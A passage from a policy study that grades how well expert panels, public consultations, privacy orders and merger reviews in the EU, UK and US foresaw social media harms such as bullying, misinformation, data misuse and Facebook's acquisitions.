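| ENISA | Strangers using profiles to find children | Yes | Yes | Yes | Advice only | Foreseen or false alarm, depending on later evidence |
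| ENISA | Misuse of personal data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Advice only | Foreseen |
| ENISA | Harm to mental health | Yes | Only through bullies and predators | Yes | Advice only | Partly foreseen |
| ENISA | Compulsive use | In the story only | No | No | No | Partly foreseen |
| World Economic Forum | Misinformation | Yes | Yes, except for ranking | Yes, by the editors | Advice only | Foreseen |
| World Economic Forum | Political manipulation | Yes | In part | No | No | Partly foreseen |

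### Who was supposed to act

ENISA made 18 recommendations. Six are for governments, the police and civil society, and include collecting statistics on abuse, training more investigators and running awareness campaigns. Six are for parents and teachers, who should learn more about the technology and talk to teenagers about it. The last six come under the heading "Teenagers", and there is no separate heading for companies.

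The experts gave each risk an "owner", meaning the people exposed to it, and then used almost the same groups for their recommendations. A social network is not exposed to bullying in the way a child is, so it owned no risk and received no advice.

The detailed recommendations do involve companies. ENISA wanted governments to reconsider their fines for privacy breaches, so that the fines would have a real effect on firms that traded in personal data without consent. Under "Teenagers" it recommended security settings designed for young users, an assessment of privacy risks before some services launched, and making a user's age part of every login. Teenagers could do none of this themselves, so in practice the work would have fallen to companies. But no heading covered the duties of the social networks themselves. *New report*, ENISA's news release announcing the study, listed stronger police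 forces first among its key recommendations.

The study uses the phrase "duty of care" many times, always for what parents and schools owe a child. In 2019 British ministers used it for a platform's legal duty to take reasonable steps to protect its users from foreseeable harm.

The World Economic Forum also relied on users, but had considered the alternatives more carefully. Its editors discussed legal limits on anonymity and free speech, but feared that misguided attempts at prevention might be more dangerous than the digital wildfires themselves. A recent example was the revised telecommunications treaty that the United States had refused to sign in Dubai in December 2012, because critics believed it would give governments cover for censorship. The editors hoped that people would develop a "healthy scepticism", as radio audiences had done after a 1938 dramatization of *The War of the Worlds*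 convinced some Americans that Martians had landed. They thought software that flagged disputed claims might help.

The editors offered some evidence that this was already happening. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in October 2012, a Twitter user falsely reported that the floor of the stock exchange was under three feet of water. The correction drew more retweets at its peak than the false report did. Fake photographs of sharks in the streets of New Jersey also spread more widely than the false report, and the editors guessed that people were more careful with claims that could have serious consequences.

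One storm is limited evidence, and the editors had already noted as a weakness that nobody had an interest in continuing to believe the exchange was flooded. Voters often do have an interest in believing the worst of the other side's candidate. Scepticism is a reasonable defense against a rumor in an emergency, but it may lead a group of like-minded people to distrust the correction. The editors admitted that claims people dispute for ideological reasons would remain difficult.

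### A panel on what governments would do

The fourth exercise grew out of the Forum's report. It was a British study of rumor and hate speech on social media, funded by a public research council, that ran from 18 November 2014 to 17 November 2016 (Jirotka, *Digital Wildfire project*, 2018). One part was a policy Delphi, a survey in which anonymous experts answer in rounds and see a summary of one another's answers before each new round. The panel's answers date from 2015 and 2016 (University of Oxford, *Digital Wildfire project Delphi panel on the responsible governance of social media*, 2017). The American election took place nine days before the project ended, so the panel finished before most of the revelations about it.

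*Forecasting the governance of harmful social media communications* (Edwards, Webb and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of a three-round expert panel. The team approached 56 people from four groups: lawyers, academics, staff of social media companies, and members of institutions, a group meant to cover the police, teachers and campaigners against hate. Nineteen answered the first round, 17 the second and 13 the third. The numbered labels on their quoted comments go up to seven for lawyers, five for academics, five for institutions and two for platforms. These add up to 19, so lawyers were probably the largest group. The category for users consisted of academics, and teenagers had no group of their own.

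In the first round the panelists said in their own words whether they recognized digital wildfires and what, if anything, anyone should do about them. Most recognized them, but some disliked the term. One lawyer thought it impossible to tell a wildfire from gossip, a moral panic or genuine interest in the news. In the second round they rated the technical and political feasibility of possible measures, including prosecuting users, penalizing or licensing platforms, and automatic blocking.

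A majority found only two of the measures feasible in both senses, and both rely on users to act first. One was teaching users to regulate themselves, through school programs and public campaigns that included victims' stories. The other was giving users panic and report buttons, which would prompt the platform's administrators to remove a post.

The panelists raised serious objections to stronger measures. People disagree about what counts as harm, there was no neutral judge to decide disputed cases, and there was no settled understanding of a platform's "duty of care". A member of the platform group warned that heavy legislation could hold back innovation and provoke a public backlash. One of the lawyers doubted that it was ever right to press platforms to adopt a single idea of care for their users.

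In the third round the panel judged how likely five scenarios were. Most thought liberal democracies would put little effort into enforcement and more into making users resilient. They did not expect this to satisfy the public's demand for protection. They thought governments would accept harm to vulnerable groups in exchange for the political and economic benefits of social media.

This forecast held in the UK for a few years and then failed. Ministers proposed a statutory duty of care in 2019, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, which puts binding duties on platforms and lets Ofcom fine them. The panel was right that help would be slow, since a child who was 13 when it finished in 2016 was about 20 when the Act became law.

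A policy Delphi is supposed to set out plausible futures for people to argue about, and Edwards and colleagues did not present their result as a prediction of particular events. A government that read it as a warning could have deliberately proved it wrong. Still, the design probably pushed the panel toward pessimism. Before the first round began, the team's theory of regulation already included a category for tolerating harm, which it called "accommodation". In the third round, panelists had to forecast what governments would do in light of the second round's views on feasibility, so a measure that looked politically impossible in 2016 was likely to look permanently improbable. Public opinion can make such a measure possible within months, and a panel cannot easily judge the effect of future scandals.

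The policy Delphi kept opinions that most of the panel did not share, because its organizers were not looking for agreement. The method can therefore preserve remarks like Fogg's, which the FTC's staff left out of their report. One lawyer on the panel pointed out that platforms already filtered what people saw, as in Facebook's news stream, so they could filter out harmful posts if they chose. Another thought education campaigns were a poor way to correct people's errors of judgment and preferred changing the product, because "defaults and architecture matter". Of everything the experts said in the four exercises, these two comments come nearest to identifying the recommender system as something a government might want to change.

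The panel's results took a long time to reach anyone who could use them. The data were under embargo until February 2018, and Edwards and colleagues' article came out in November 2020, the year after ministers announced their plan for a duty of care.

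## Public consultations and parliamentary inquiries in the EU and the UK

The researchers who ran the policy Delphi chose whom to ask. In a government's public consultation, anyone may reply, and officials control only the questions. Parliamentary committees also accept written evidence from anyone, then choose which witnesses to question in person. Both methods can bring in people officials would not think to put on an expert panel, but they favor those who hear about them in time and are used to writing to governments.

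### What 54 respondents told the Commission

In July 2008 the European Commission posted three questionnaires about children's online safety on its website and notified subscribers to its safer internet mailing list. The questionnaire on social networking drew 54 replies from child welfare and consumer groups, youth panels, companies, researchers and some public authorities, according to the Commission's summary, *Public Consultation on Online Social Networking*.

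Respondents thought that bullying and loss of privacy were the dangers children were most likely to meet. They mostly used "bullying" to mean things children do to others they know, such as passing around photographs or spreading rumors. A Danish survey of 1,500 minors found such behavior far more common than exploitation by adults. Respondents' privacy concerns included identity theft, the sale of user databases and targeted marketing. They thought sexual approaches by adults were less likely but very serious, and some warned that nobody knew the true number, because reported cases depended on how hard the authorities looked.

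This was a better order of priorities than that of the FTC staff, who a few months earlier had written at length about strangers and not at all about bullying. Respondents also admitted how little anyone knew. Several quoted evidence to the Byron Review, a British inquiry into children and digital technology, that distinguished risk from actual harm. Researchers could count the children who had posted a phone number but had much more trouble counting those harmed as a result, and respondents wanted research on that.

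The Commission had asked which risks minors were likely to face, how much control parents should have over their children's accounts, which tools would protect minors, and what governments should do. Respondents had no reason to write about elections or the news. Compulsive use and depression would have fitted under the question about risks, but neither appears in the summary.

All the respondents supported self-regulation. Charities and child protection agencies added that someone independent should check whether companies complied, and several respondents wanted laws to cover the most serious risks. One German organization proposed standards that varied by age. Sites for children under 14 would screen posts before publishing them and collect very little personal information, while sites for older teenagers would have more freedom. The summary also refers to the service providers' "duty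 of care". Three years later, ENISA used that phrase only for parents and schools.

### Seven principles and three rounds of tests

The Commission was already inclined toward self-regulation. In 2008 it set up a task force of companies, researchers and child welfare groups to agree on voluntary guidelines, and mediated between them. It cited an earlier agreement with mobile phone operators as its model (European Commission, 2008). On 10 February 2009, 17 companies, including Facebook, MySpace, Bebo and Google, signed the Safer Social Networking Principles (European Commission, 2009).

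Under the seven Principles, companies would explain safety to children and parents, keep services suitable for their users' ages, give users tools to protect themselves, make it easy to report abuse, respond to reports of illegal content, encourage users to be careful with personal information, and look for prohibited content themselves.

Staksrud and Lobe's *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Safer Social Networking Principles* (2010) reported the first tests, which covered 25 services. Twenty companies had signed the Principles by then, and all but one had written a declaration of what they were doing. The testers compared the declarations with the Principles, then opened accounts to see whether the services matched the declarations.

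Fourteen services claimed to make the profiles of under-18s private by default, and the testers confirmed this at seven. Five others left some information public, and two had no particular restrictions. Six services that had not made the claim also had the setting. The testers also sent 22 services a message from an underage user asking for help, and 13 never replied. When a site turned away an 11-year-old, the tester tried again as a 15-year-old. Seven services let the tester in after a change to the date of birth, and two more did so once the tester also deleted a cookie. Another 12 still refused, but every tester eventually got in by creating a new profile on the same computer. Only three of the 25 services had any information about self-harm.

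Staksrud and Lobe still rated 12 services good or excellent at doing what they had declared, 10 fair and none poor. A company that promised little could do well on that measure. Out-Law News reported that Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible, said she expected all companies to do more.

The Commission tested again between December 2010 and January 2011 and found that only Bebo and MySpace, out of 14 sites, limited minors' profiles to approved contacts by default, according to its *Digital Agenda* (2011). Ten of the 14 answered requests for help, up from five the year before, and 12 kept minors' profiles out of search engines, up from six. Reding's successor, Neelie Kroes, said she was disappointed about the privacy settings. MediaLaws' *Digital Agenda* (2011) describes a final round covering nine other services, including YouTube and Xbox Live. Seven answered requests for help, but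 again only two had private profiles by default.

Across the two rounds, 17 of 23 services answered a child who asked for help, and four kept children's profiles private unless the child chose otherwise. Answering messages takes some staff time, but a private default makes it harder for members to find one another and so slows a network's growth. It is not surprising that companies resisted it. Kroes next turned to a coalition of chief executives, which was also voluntary.

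The tests were honest and fairly thorough, and the Commission published results that embarrassed it. But they measured settings and replies, so testers could not tell whether bullying had become rarer. They also examined profiles and messages but not the feed, where, by 2011, Facebook's members saw most of what others posted.

### A consultation about every kind of platform

The European Commission's next large consultation ran from 24 September 2015 to 6 January 2016 and drew 1,034 replies, according to its *Synopsis Report on the Public Consultation on the Regulatory Environment for Platforms* (2016). It covered search engines, shops, payment systems, music services, social networks and taxi apps. EDRi (2016), a network of digital rights groups, called "platform" a dubious label for such different things. Communia, a group that campaigns for looser copyright, objected in its response, *Regulatory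 environment for platforms, online intermediaries, data and cloud computing* (2015), that "it will never be clear what types of platforms the responses refer to".

The Commission's form had questions about sponsored search results, fake reviews, terms of use, personal data, prices that varied by customer, contracts with suppliers, copyright, and moving data from one service to another. A separate part covered illegal content, defined broadly enough to include terrorism, child abuse and incitement to hatred. Respondents could list other problems under an open question, which Communia used to complain that platforms removed lawful posts too readily, citing a ten-year-old's video of his Lego figures among its examples. The Commission did not ask about lawful posts that might harm a reader, about elections, or about how much time people spent online.

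In the question closest to recommender systems, the Commission asked whether people had seen information that a platform had adapted to their interests, and about 85 percent said they had. It then asked whether the terms of use were easy to understand, but not whether the adaptation had helped or harmed anyone.

The European Commission published its conclusions in *Online Platforms and the Digital Single Market* on 25 May 2016. It reported that children aged 11 to 16 were up to 20 percent more likely to see hate messages than in 2010, and mentioned pornography, child sexual abuse and incitement to terrorism. It decided to keep the existing rule that platforms are not liable for illegal posts they don't know about. It proposed a law to make video-sharing platforms protect children and stop incitement to hatred, and relied on voluntary action for most of the rest.

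On politics, the Commission wrote a month before the Brexit referendum, and less than six months before the American election, that people needed to understand how platforms filter and personalize information, especially when it influences "their participation in civic or democratic life". The Commission had identified the right part of the product, but here it treated the problem as one of consumer transparency and did not say what could go wrong. It also cited a Eurobarometer survey in which 72 percent of Europeans polled wanted rules to limit how far platforms showed people different results based on their data, but none of its proposals set such limits.

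Suppliers, the businesses that sold through platforms, did better. Nine in ten respondents who answered on the subject thought platforms could treat them better. The Commission promised to investigate, and in 2019 the EU adopted a regulation on unfair practices toward them. The EU also acted to protect children, through the 2018 law on video-sharing platforms, but there was much less dispute about whether the harm to suppliers was real.

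### Asking about fake news

The 2015 questionnaire had mentioned misinformation only in the form of fake reviews. Between November 2017 and February 2018, the Commission held a consultation on fake news and online disinformation, which received 2,986 replies, nearly all from individuals. Respondents thought false stories were most likely to do harm in politics, immigration, security and the treatment of minorities. The consultation excluded content that was already illegal, so it was the Commission's first large consultation on lawful posts that might harm the public.

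In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed a code of practice on disinformation, which was again voluntary. The largest platforms had no legal duty to assess such risks until the Digital Services Act.

This consultation does not count as foresight, because it opened a year after the 2016 American election. The Commission could have asked the same questions in 2015, more than two years after the World Economic Forum wrote about digital wildfires.

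| Exercise | Harm | Named? | Mechanism given? | Ranked as important? | Action aimed at it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 consultation | Bullying | Yes | Yes | Yes | Voluntary principles | Foreseen |
| 2008 consultation | Misuse of personal data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Voluntary principles | Foreseen |
| 2008 consultation | Strangers using profiles to find children | Yes | No | Yes, below bullying | Voluntary principles | Partly foreseen |
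| 2008 consultation | Harm to mental health | No | No | No | No | Missed |
| 2008 consultation | Compulsive use | No | No | No | No | Missed |
| 2015–16 consultation and communication | Market power over suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Regulation in 2019 | Foreseen |
| 2015–16 consultation and communication | Hateful or violent videos reaching children | Yes | No | Yes | Law in 2018 | Partly foreseen |
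| 2015–16 consultation and communication | Political manipulation | In one sentence | No | No | No | Partly foreseen |
| 2015–16 consultation and communication | Misinformation | Fake reviews only | No | No | No | Missed |

### From a voluntary code to a duty of care

The British government also began with voluntary measures. In October 2017 it published the *Internet Safety Strategy*, a green paper (a document that invites comments on early ideas). Woods and Perrin (2019) point out in *Online harm reduction* that the green paper listed harms without settling on policies. Its plans included a code of practice on bullying, insults and intimidation. The Digital Economy Act of that year required ministers to write the code but did not require platforms to follow it.

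In May 2018, after reading the consultation replies, ministers said they would prepare legislation. Other influences included the Conservative Party's 2017 manifesto promise to make Britain the safest place in the world to be online, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data, which had broken in March.

Meanwhile the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee was inquiring into social media and young people's health. Its January 2019 report has a long chapter on regulation, and the witnesses were much less patient with self-regulation than the respondents of 2008 had been. The Byron Review had proposed a voluntary code ten years earlier. The NSPCC, a children's charity, told the committee that 13 previous codes and similar schemes had failed to meaningfully reduce children's exposure to harm. The Royal Society for Public Health, however, still wanted to give the industry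 a chance to regulate itself.

Becca, a teenager, said she reported posts that clearly broke the rules and was often told that they did not. Orlaith, also a teenager, said she knew of people who had reported adults for messaging young girls, and that none of the content came down. Google's figures suggest that the outcome depended on who made the report. YouTube took down 88 percent of what approved organizations reported under its "trusted flagger" scheme, compared with 32 percent overall. The gap could mean that ordinary users report many posts that break no rule, or that reviewers dismiss their reports too quickly.

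The committee also looked at Germany, where a law in force since January 2018 allowed fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to remove illegal hate speech quickly. In the first six months, Google acted on 56,297 of the 214,827 YouTube items it received complaints about, and Twitter acted on 28,645 of 264,818 complaints. Facebook, with far more members than Twitter, reported complaints about 1,704 posts, probably because it counted only complaints submitted on a special form. Such figures are hard to compare, and the committee wanted rules on what companies must publish.

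Internet Matters, a safety charity, also told the committee that some sites aimed to keep people online for as long as possible and that almost no rules covered this. The report quotes James Williams, a former Google product designer, who wrote that technology companies measured success by time spent, clicks and scrolling. Nearly every earlier document omits this design goal, although by 2019 critics had been describing it for years.

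The committee recommended that platforms have a legal duty of care toward users under 18, enforced by a regulator with a statutory code. It wanted the regulator in place by October 2019.

### Woods and Perrin's proposal

The committee took the idea of a duty of care from Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant who had helped create Ofcom. They first suggested it on a charity's blog in February 2018. Woods and Perrin argued that everything on a social media service results from the company's decisions about its software, its terms of service and the money it spends on enforcing them. They therefore thought the company should answer for foreseeable harm on its service, much as the owner of a building must keep it safe for visitors. They modelled the duty on the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which states a general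 duty and leaves employers to work out how to meet it.

The regulator would not rule on individual posts. In Perrin and Woods (2018), in *How would a social media harm regulator work?*, the process is a repeated cycle:

1. The regulator consults on a template for measuring harms.
2. Each company measures the harms on its own service and publishes the results.
3. The company publishes a plan to reduce them, and the public and the regulator comment on it.
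4. After enough time for the plan to work, the company measures again.

If harms had not fallen, the company would have to try again or face a penalty. They suggested fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

The cycle offers a way around the Collingridge dilemma, because the second measurement could reveal a new harm even if nobody had predicted it. This depends on the template covering the right things, which is Croy's objection to Collingridge again. For example, a company that measured only reported abuse would not notice that its users were sleeping less.

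Research often showed that heavy users had more problems without showing that social media had caused them, and products changed too fast for long trials to keep up. Woods and Perrin therefore also proposed applying the precautionary principle, under which governments may act on good but incomplete evidence of serious harm. Critics such as the lawyer Graham Smith objected that the duty to keep a building safe mostly concerns physical injury. People disagree much more about which words are dangerous than about whether a loose stair is.

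Perrin and Woods did look ahead in one respect. In a May 2018 post, they imagined a riot in which people die after the instigators exploit design flaws that the regulator had warned a platform about. They asked whether fines would be enough, or whether the regulator should be able to have a director imprisoned or the service switched off, and they thought the question needed more debate.

### Eighty harms in eight reports

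The government's *Online Harms White Paper*, published on 8 April 2019, set out plans for legislation, including a statutory duty of care and a regulator. It listed 23 harms in three groups. The first contained harms with a clear legal definition, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse. The second contained less clearly defined harms, such as cyberbullying, disinformation and the advocacy of self-harm. The third covered children's access to pornography and other unsuitable material, with "excessive screen time" in brackets.

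This was one of eight official reports on platforms published in the UK between September 2018 and February 2020. Kretschmer, Furgał and Schlesinger (2021), in *The emergence of platform regulation in the UK*, coded the eight by hand and found more than 80 distinct harms, including 16 in Ofcom's discussion paper alone.

Each body named harms related to its own job. The competition authority wrote about data extraction and dominant firms. A review of journalism by the economist Frances Cairncross concentrated on newspapers' lost advertising revenue, and the Commons committee investigating disinformation concentrated on elections. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the government on data and AI, was studying online targeting and was the one that listed polarization and bias in content recommendations. Committees with different briefs can therefore cover more harms together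 than any one of them would, provided someone reads all their reports.

The officials were preoccupied with Facebook and Google, the two firms that had caused the most recent scandals. *The Emergence of Platform Regulation in the UK*, the later journal version of the study, counts 4,325 references to firms. Facebook and its subsidiaries received 1,735 and Google and its subsidiaries 1,585, together 76 percent of the total. Chinese firms received 61, although TikTok was already spreading among British teenagers.

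The total of 80 depends on coders' judgment, such as whether they count trolling and harassment as one harm or two. It also measures recognition more than foresight, because newspapers had reported most of these harms by late 2018. Kretschmer and colleagues suggest that a "moral panic" over lawful but undesirable behavior had distracted officials from practical questions, such as who decides that a post must come down and how its author can appeal.

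### What the Online Safety Act kept

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. Its duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, and its main duties to protect children that July, more than six years after the White Paper. Ministers originally wanted the largest platforms to deal with some lawful content that was harmful to adults. They dropped this plan in November 2022, after critics, some in their own party, argued that companies would remove lawful speech as a precaution.

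| Harm in the White Paper | What the Act did |
|---|---|
| Terrorism, child sexual abuse, hate crime, harassment, encouraging suicide, sale of drugs and weapons | Kept: platforms must act against illegal content for all users |
| Children's access to pornography | Kept, with compulsory age checks |
| Cyberbullying and violent content | Kept for children; for adults, only where it is illegal |
| Advocacy of self-harm | Kept for children; encouraging serious self-harm became a crime; adults on the largest platforms get tools to filter it |
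| Disinformation | Mostly dropped, except for foreign interference and knowingly false messages meant to cause harm |
| Lawful extremist content | Dropped for adults, apart from optional tools to filter abuse and hatred |
| Under-13s using social media | Partly kept: platforms must apply their own age limits consistently |
| Excessive screen time | Mostly dropped, though platforms must consider features that affect how much children use them |

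The White Paper's list of harms did not include fraud, but Parliament added it after banks and consumer groups campaigned for its inclusion.

The Act also kept part of Woods and Perrin's emphasis on design. When a platform assesses the risks to children, it must consider its algorithms and features such as autoplay. But Parliament wrote the children's duties around kinds of content, so a feed that keeps a 13-year-old awake until 2 a.m. with harmless football clips falls largely outside them. Disinformation was the largest omission, given how much of the pressure for a law had come from the 2016 elections. Ministers reasonably feared putting a regulator in charge of political truth, and no one had shown them a convincing way to regulate disinformation without doing so.

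### Who replies

Replies to a consultation are not a representative sample of the public. In a 2015–16 consultation, the European Commission heard from 195 business associations, 125 businesses and 12 consumer associations. It also received 10,599 contributions through one campaign group, OpenMedia, ten times as many as all the other replies combined. OpenMedia had reworded the questions, and 71.5 percent of these respondents lived outside the EU. The Commission sensibly counted the group's summary as a single reply, but a majority in a consultation still mostly reflects who organized to respond.

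Perrin and Woods (2018) explain in *Can Society Rein in Social Media?* why this worked against people harmed by social media. When the internet disrupted other industries, the losers were often established companies that could pay for lobbyists. Bullied teenagers and abused candidates, by contrast, were scattered, had little money and wanted different things. The traditional media had lost a great deal to platforms, but they opposed any regulation that might restrict speech.

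Organized respondents are very useful for identifying the side effects of a proposed rule because they know the practical details. Communia's warning about wrongful removals was specific and included examples. Andrew Przybylski of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Commons committee that age checks would teach young people to use VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and could push them toward insecure services. When age checks for pornography became compulsory in July 2025, VPN apps rose to the top of British download charts, although the charts don't show how many of the new users were children.

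Respondents are much less useful on facts that only the companies have. A parent can report that a daughter has stopped eating, but not what a recommender system showed her in the preceding weeks or how many other girls saw the same things. MPs could put such questions to the companies in person, but did not always get an answer. Facebook and Google told the committee how many people reviewed content worldwide. Twitter refused, saying that it increasingly relied on technology and that the number of moderators was an incomplete measure.

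## Privacy orders and merger approvals

Twitter could refuse to answer MPs, but a regulator with an open investigation can usually compel a company to hand over documents. Privacy cases and merger reviews therefore ought to rest on better information than consultations do. Regulators who issue a privacy order predict that its terms will stop a harm from recurring, and those who approve a merger predict that competition will survive it. These predictions are also easier to check than most, because each concerns a particular company.

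### The FTC's advice and its case against Facebook

In December 2010, after a year of public roundtables, FTC staff published a preliminary report on privacy. Among the themes of the roundtables, according to Mondaq's *FTC Proposed Framework for Protecting Consumer Privacy*, were that people did not understand how companies collected and used their data and that the line between anonymous and identifiable data was blurring. The staff had much less faith in self-regulation than the agency had expressed in its Tech-ade report two years earlier. The law firm Foley & Lardner quotes their judgment that the industry's efforts "have been too slow" and had not yet protected people adequately.

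In its final report, *Protecting Consumer Privacy in an Era of Rapid Change* (March 2012), the FTC asked Congress to consider a general privacy law, along with laws on data security and data brokers, and urged companies to adopt best practices in the meantime. It did not plan to enforce those practices where they went further than existing law (JD Supra, *FTC Releases Final Privacy Report*). The FTC also said it would work with industry to complete "Do Not Track", a browser setting that would tell websites not to follow a user around the internet. Advertisers and browser makers never agreed on what a website had to do when it received the signal, and the group writing the standard closed in January 2019. Congress still had not passed a general privacy law when the FTC fined Facebook in July 2019.

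The FTC had more control over individual cases. In December 2009, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, and several allies complained to the FTC about Facebook. According to EPIC's *FTC Facebook Settlement*, they argued, among other things, that Facebook's policies on outside developers were misleading. Canada's privacy commissioner had criticized the same developers' access to personal data a few months earlier.

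On 29 November 2011 the FTC announced a settlement with Facebook and published an eight-count complaint. It alleged that Facebook had told users that apps would receive only the information they needed to work, when apps could reach nearly all of a user's personal data. It also alleged that users who restricted their posts to "Friends Only" were still sharing them with the apps their friends used. The data that later went to Cambridge Analytica was collected through this kind of access.

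The settlement barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' express consent before making changes that overrode their settings. Facebook also had to run a comprehensive privacy program and have independent auditors certify it every two years for 20 years. Each violation could cost Facebook up to $16,000. The FTC made the order final in August 2012, over the dissent of one commissioner, J. Thomas Rosch. He doubted, among other things, that it clearly covered what apps on Facebook told people about sharing their information.

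### How the data reached Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy whose clients included American presidential campaigns. It obtained the data in 2014 and 2015, while the order was in force:

1. Facebook had let outside developers build apps for its site since 2007. Someone who installed an app could give it access to data about their friends as well as about themselves.
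2. In May 2012 Facebook added a notice to its main privacy page saying that friends' apps could receive a user's information. Four months after the order became final, it removed the notice and continued the sharing, according to the FTC (2019).
3. In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, created an app that he later used for a personality quiz. Facebook generally did not screen developers. It asked them to accept its terms and relied on punishing violations that it heard about afterward.
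4. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop giving apps data about users' friends, but it gave existing apps another year. Kogan's app qualified.
5. About 270,000 people took the quiz. Facebook later estimated that the app might have collected data on as many as 87 million, or about 320 for every person who took it. Choosing the strictest sharing settings did not protect these friends unless they had also found a separate page for apps and opted out there.
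6. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, which Facebook's terms did not allow. Facebook found out in 2015 and asked the firm to delete the data, but it does not appear to have checked whether the firm had done so, according to Privacy International's *Facebook reaches consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission*.

The story became a scandal in March 2018, when newspapers published a former Cambridge Analytica employee's account. Whatever effect the firm had on voters, tens of millions of people had lost control of their data in the way the FTC had described in 2011.

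### The order and its auditors

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. This was almost 20 times the largest privacy or data security penalty previously imposed anywhere, and slightly more than Facebook's average monthly revenue in 2018. Beyond Kogan's app, the FTC's complaint alleged that Facebook had kept sharing friends' data with some apps until at least June 2018, four years after promising to stop, and that how strictly it punished developers often depended on whether it profited from them. Facebook had also used phone numbers that people supplied for security to target advertising at them.

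The 2011 complaint earns the top grade on misuse of personal data, and the FTC acted on it. The failure may therefore have been in monitoring.

Facebook hired and paid its own auditor, the accounting firm PwC, which reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively over the previous two years. During those two years, Facebook had learned what Kogan had done. The 2019 order required the assessor to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what Facebook's managers said, which suggests that the FTC thought the earlier audits had relied too much on the company's word. It also gave the FTC a say in choosing the assessor.

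Some of the evidence was visible without an audit. The notice that disappeared in late 2012 had been on a page that every Facebook member could open. The European Commission's testers had already found problems at companies by opening accounts. An FTC employee with a Facebook account might have seen that the notice was gone by checking for an hour each month, although the agency had few staff to supervise the many companies under similar orders.

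The order's terms were also part of the problem, because they restricted what Facebook could say about sharing friends' data more clearly than they restricted the sharing itself. If Facebook had kept its notice on the privacy page, the FTC would have had a weaker case, and Kogan's app could still have collected data on most of the same people, since few users read such pages. Better monitoring could have prevented the transfer only if the FTC had also insisted that a reasonable privacy program included screening developers. The FTC took that position in 2019, but it had not spelled this out in the order. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, maintained that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica had deceived the company and that Facebook had not violated the order. Because Facebook settled, no court decided who was right.

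The FTC didn't anticipate that a political consultancy would want the data, and its case gave it little reason to consider that. The 2011 order therefore counts as a failure to foresee political manipulation.

The 2019 order relied less on promises. Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launching it, and Zuckerberg must personally certify the company's compliance, with criminal penalties for false certification. The review makes the company responsible for foreseeing harms, at least to privacy. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did not change the advertising business that had given Facebook a reason to break the earlier order. In 2023 the FTC accused the company of again failing to comply fully and proposed to ban it from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta, as the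 company is now called, has argued that only the federal court that approved the settlement can oversee it, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

### Instagram

Facebook announced in April 2012 that it would buy Instagram, a photo-sharing app with 13 employees and no revenue, for $1 billion. The deal needed clearance in Britain and the United States.

In Britain the question went to the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has since replaced. The OFT had to refer the deal for a full investigation if it found a realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. In its *Facebook / Instagram Inc* (2012), it considered several ways the takeover might do harm and found no such prospect.

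Facebook had launched its own photo app, Facebook Camera, in May. The OFT thought that other photo apps, such as Hipstamatic and Camera Awesome, competed with Instagram more strongly than Facebook Camera did, so users would still have a choice. It also considered whether Instagram might become a rival social network or a rival seller of advertising, but did not think Instagram was uniquely placed to do either. It took Instagram's rapid growth as evidence that new apps could expand easily, and it thought users moved between apps with fashion.

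The OFT also considered whether Facebook would cut off its competitors. BBC News' *Facebook's Instagram bid gets go-ahead from the OFT* describes a concern that people could no longer upload Instagram pictures to other sites, or pictures from other apps to Facebook. The OFT thought Facebook had little incentive to do this, since it would make both services less attractive. In December 2012, four months after the decision, Instagram took a mild step of this kind when it stopped its photos from displaying inside Twitter posts, though users could still post links to them.

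As a forecast, the decision is weakest in its use of Instagram's growth. The OFT took that growth as a sign that other apps could grow as fast, but it could equally have been a sign that Instagram was unusual. By 2018 Instagram had a billion users, and most people had forgotten Hipstamatic and Camera Awesome.

American officials explained even less. The FTC (2012) closed its investigation by five votes to none and published no reasons. In letters, it told the companies only that no further action appeared to be warranted "at this time" and that closing the case did not mean that nobody had broken the law, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Federal Trade Commission allows Facebook's Instagram acquisition to go ahead* (2012). The decision cannot be scored as a prediction, because the FTC may have agreed with the OFT or may have doubted that it could win in court.

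A congressional committee published emails in 2020 that make the FTC's silence more frustrating. In February 2012, Facebook's finance chief asked Zuckerberg whether the purpose of buying companies like Instagram would be to neutralize a potential competitor. Zuckerberg answered that this was part of it, then wrote again within the hour to say he had not meant buying them to stop them from competing. He told the committee that the FTC had seen all the documents at the time.

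### WhatsApp

In February 2014, Facebook announced a much larger purchase, the messaging service WhatsApp, for about $19 billion. WhatsApp had so little revenue that the deal fell below the EU's threshold for merger review. The European Commission examined it only because Facebook asked for one review in Brussels instead of separate ones in three member states.

The European Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in October 2014. It found that WhatsApp and Facebook's Messenger were not close competitors, because WhatsApp relied on the phone numbers in a user's address book and Messenger on a Facebook account, and many people used both. It accepted that a messaging service becomes more useful as more of a user's friends join it, which can protect a large service from smaller competitors. But it noted that people could easily install several messaging apps and that new ones kept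 appearing.

The Commission considered what would happen if Facebook used WhatsApp's data to target its advertisements, and concluded that other companies would still have enough valuable data. It said any harm to privacy was a matter for data protection law. The FTC also let the purchase proceed, but in April 2014 its head of consumer protection wrote to both companies to remind them that WhatsApp had promised its users more privacy than Facebook had, and that breaking those promises could violate Facebook's 2012 order.

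Facebook had told the Commission that it could not reliably match WhatsApp users to their Facebook accounts automatically. In August 2016 WhatsApp changed its terms so that it could link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission found that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined the company €110 million for twice giving misleading information. Facebook said the mistakes were unintentional.

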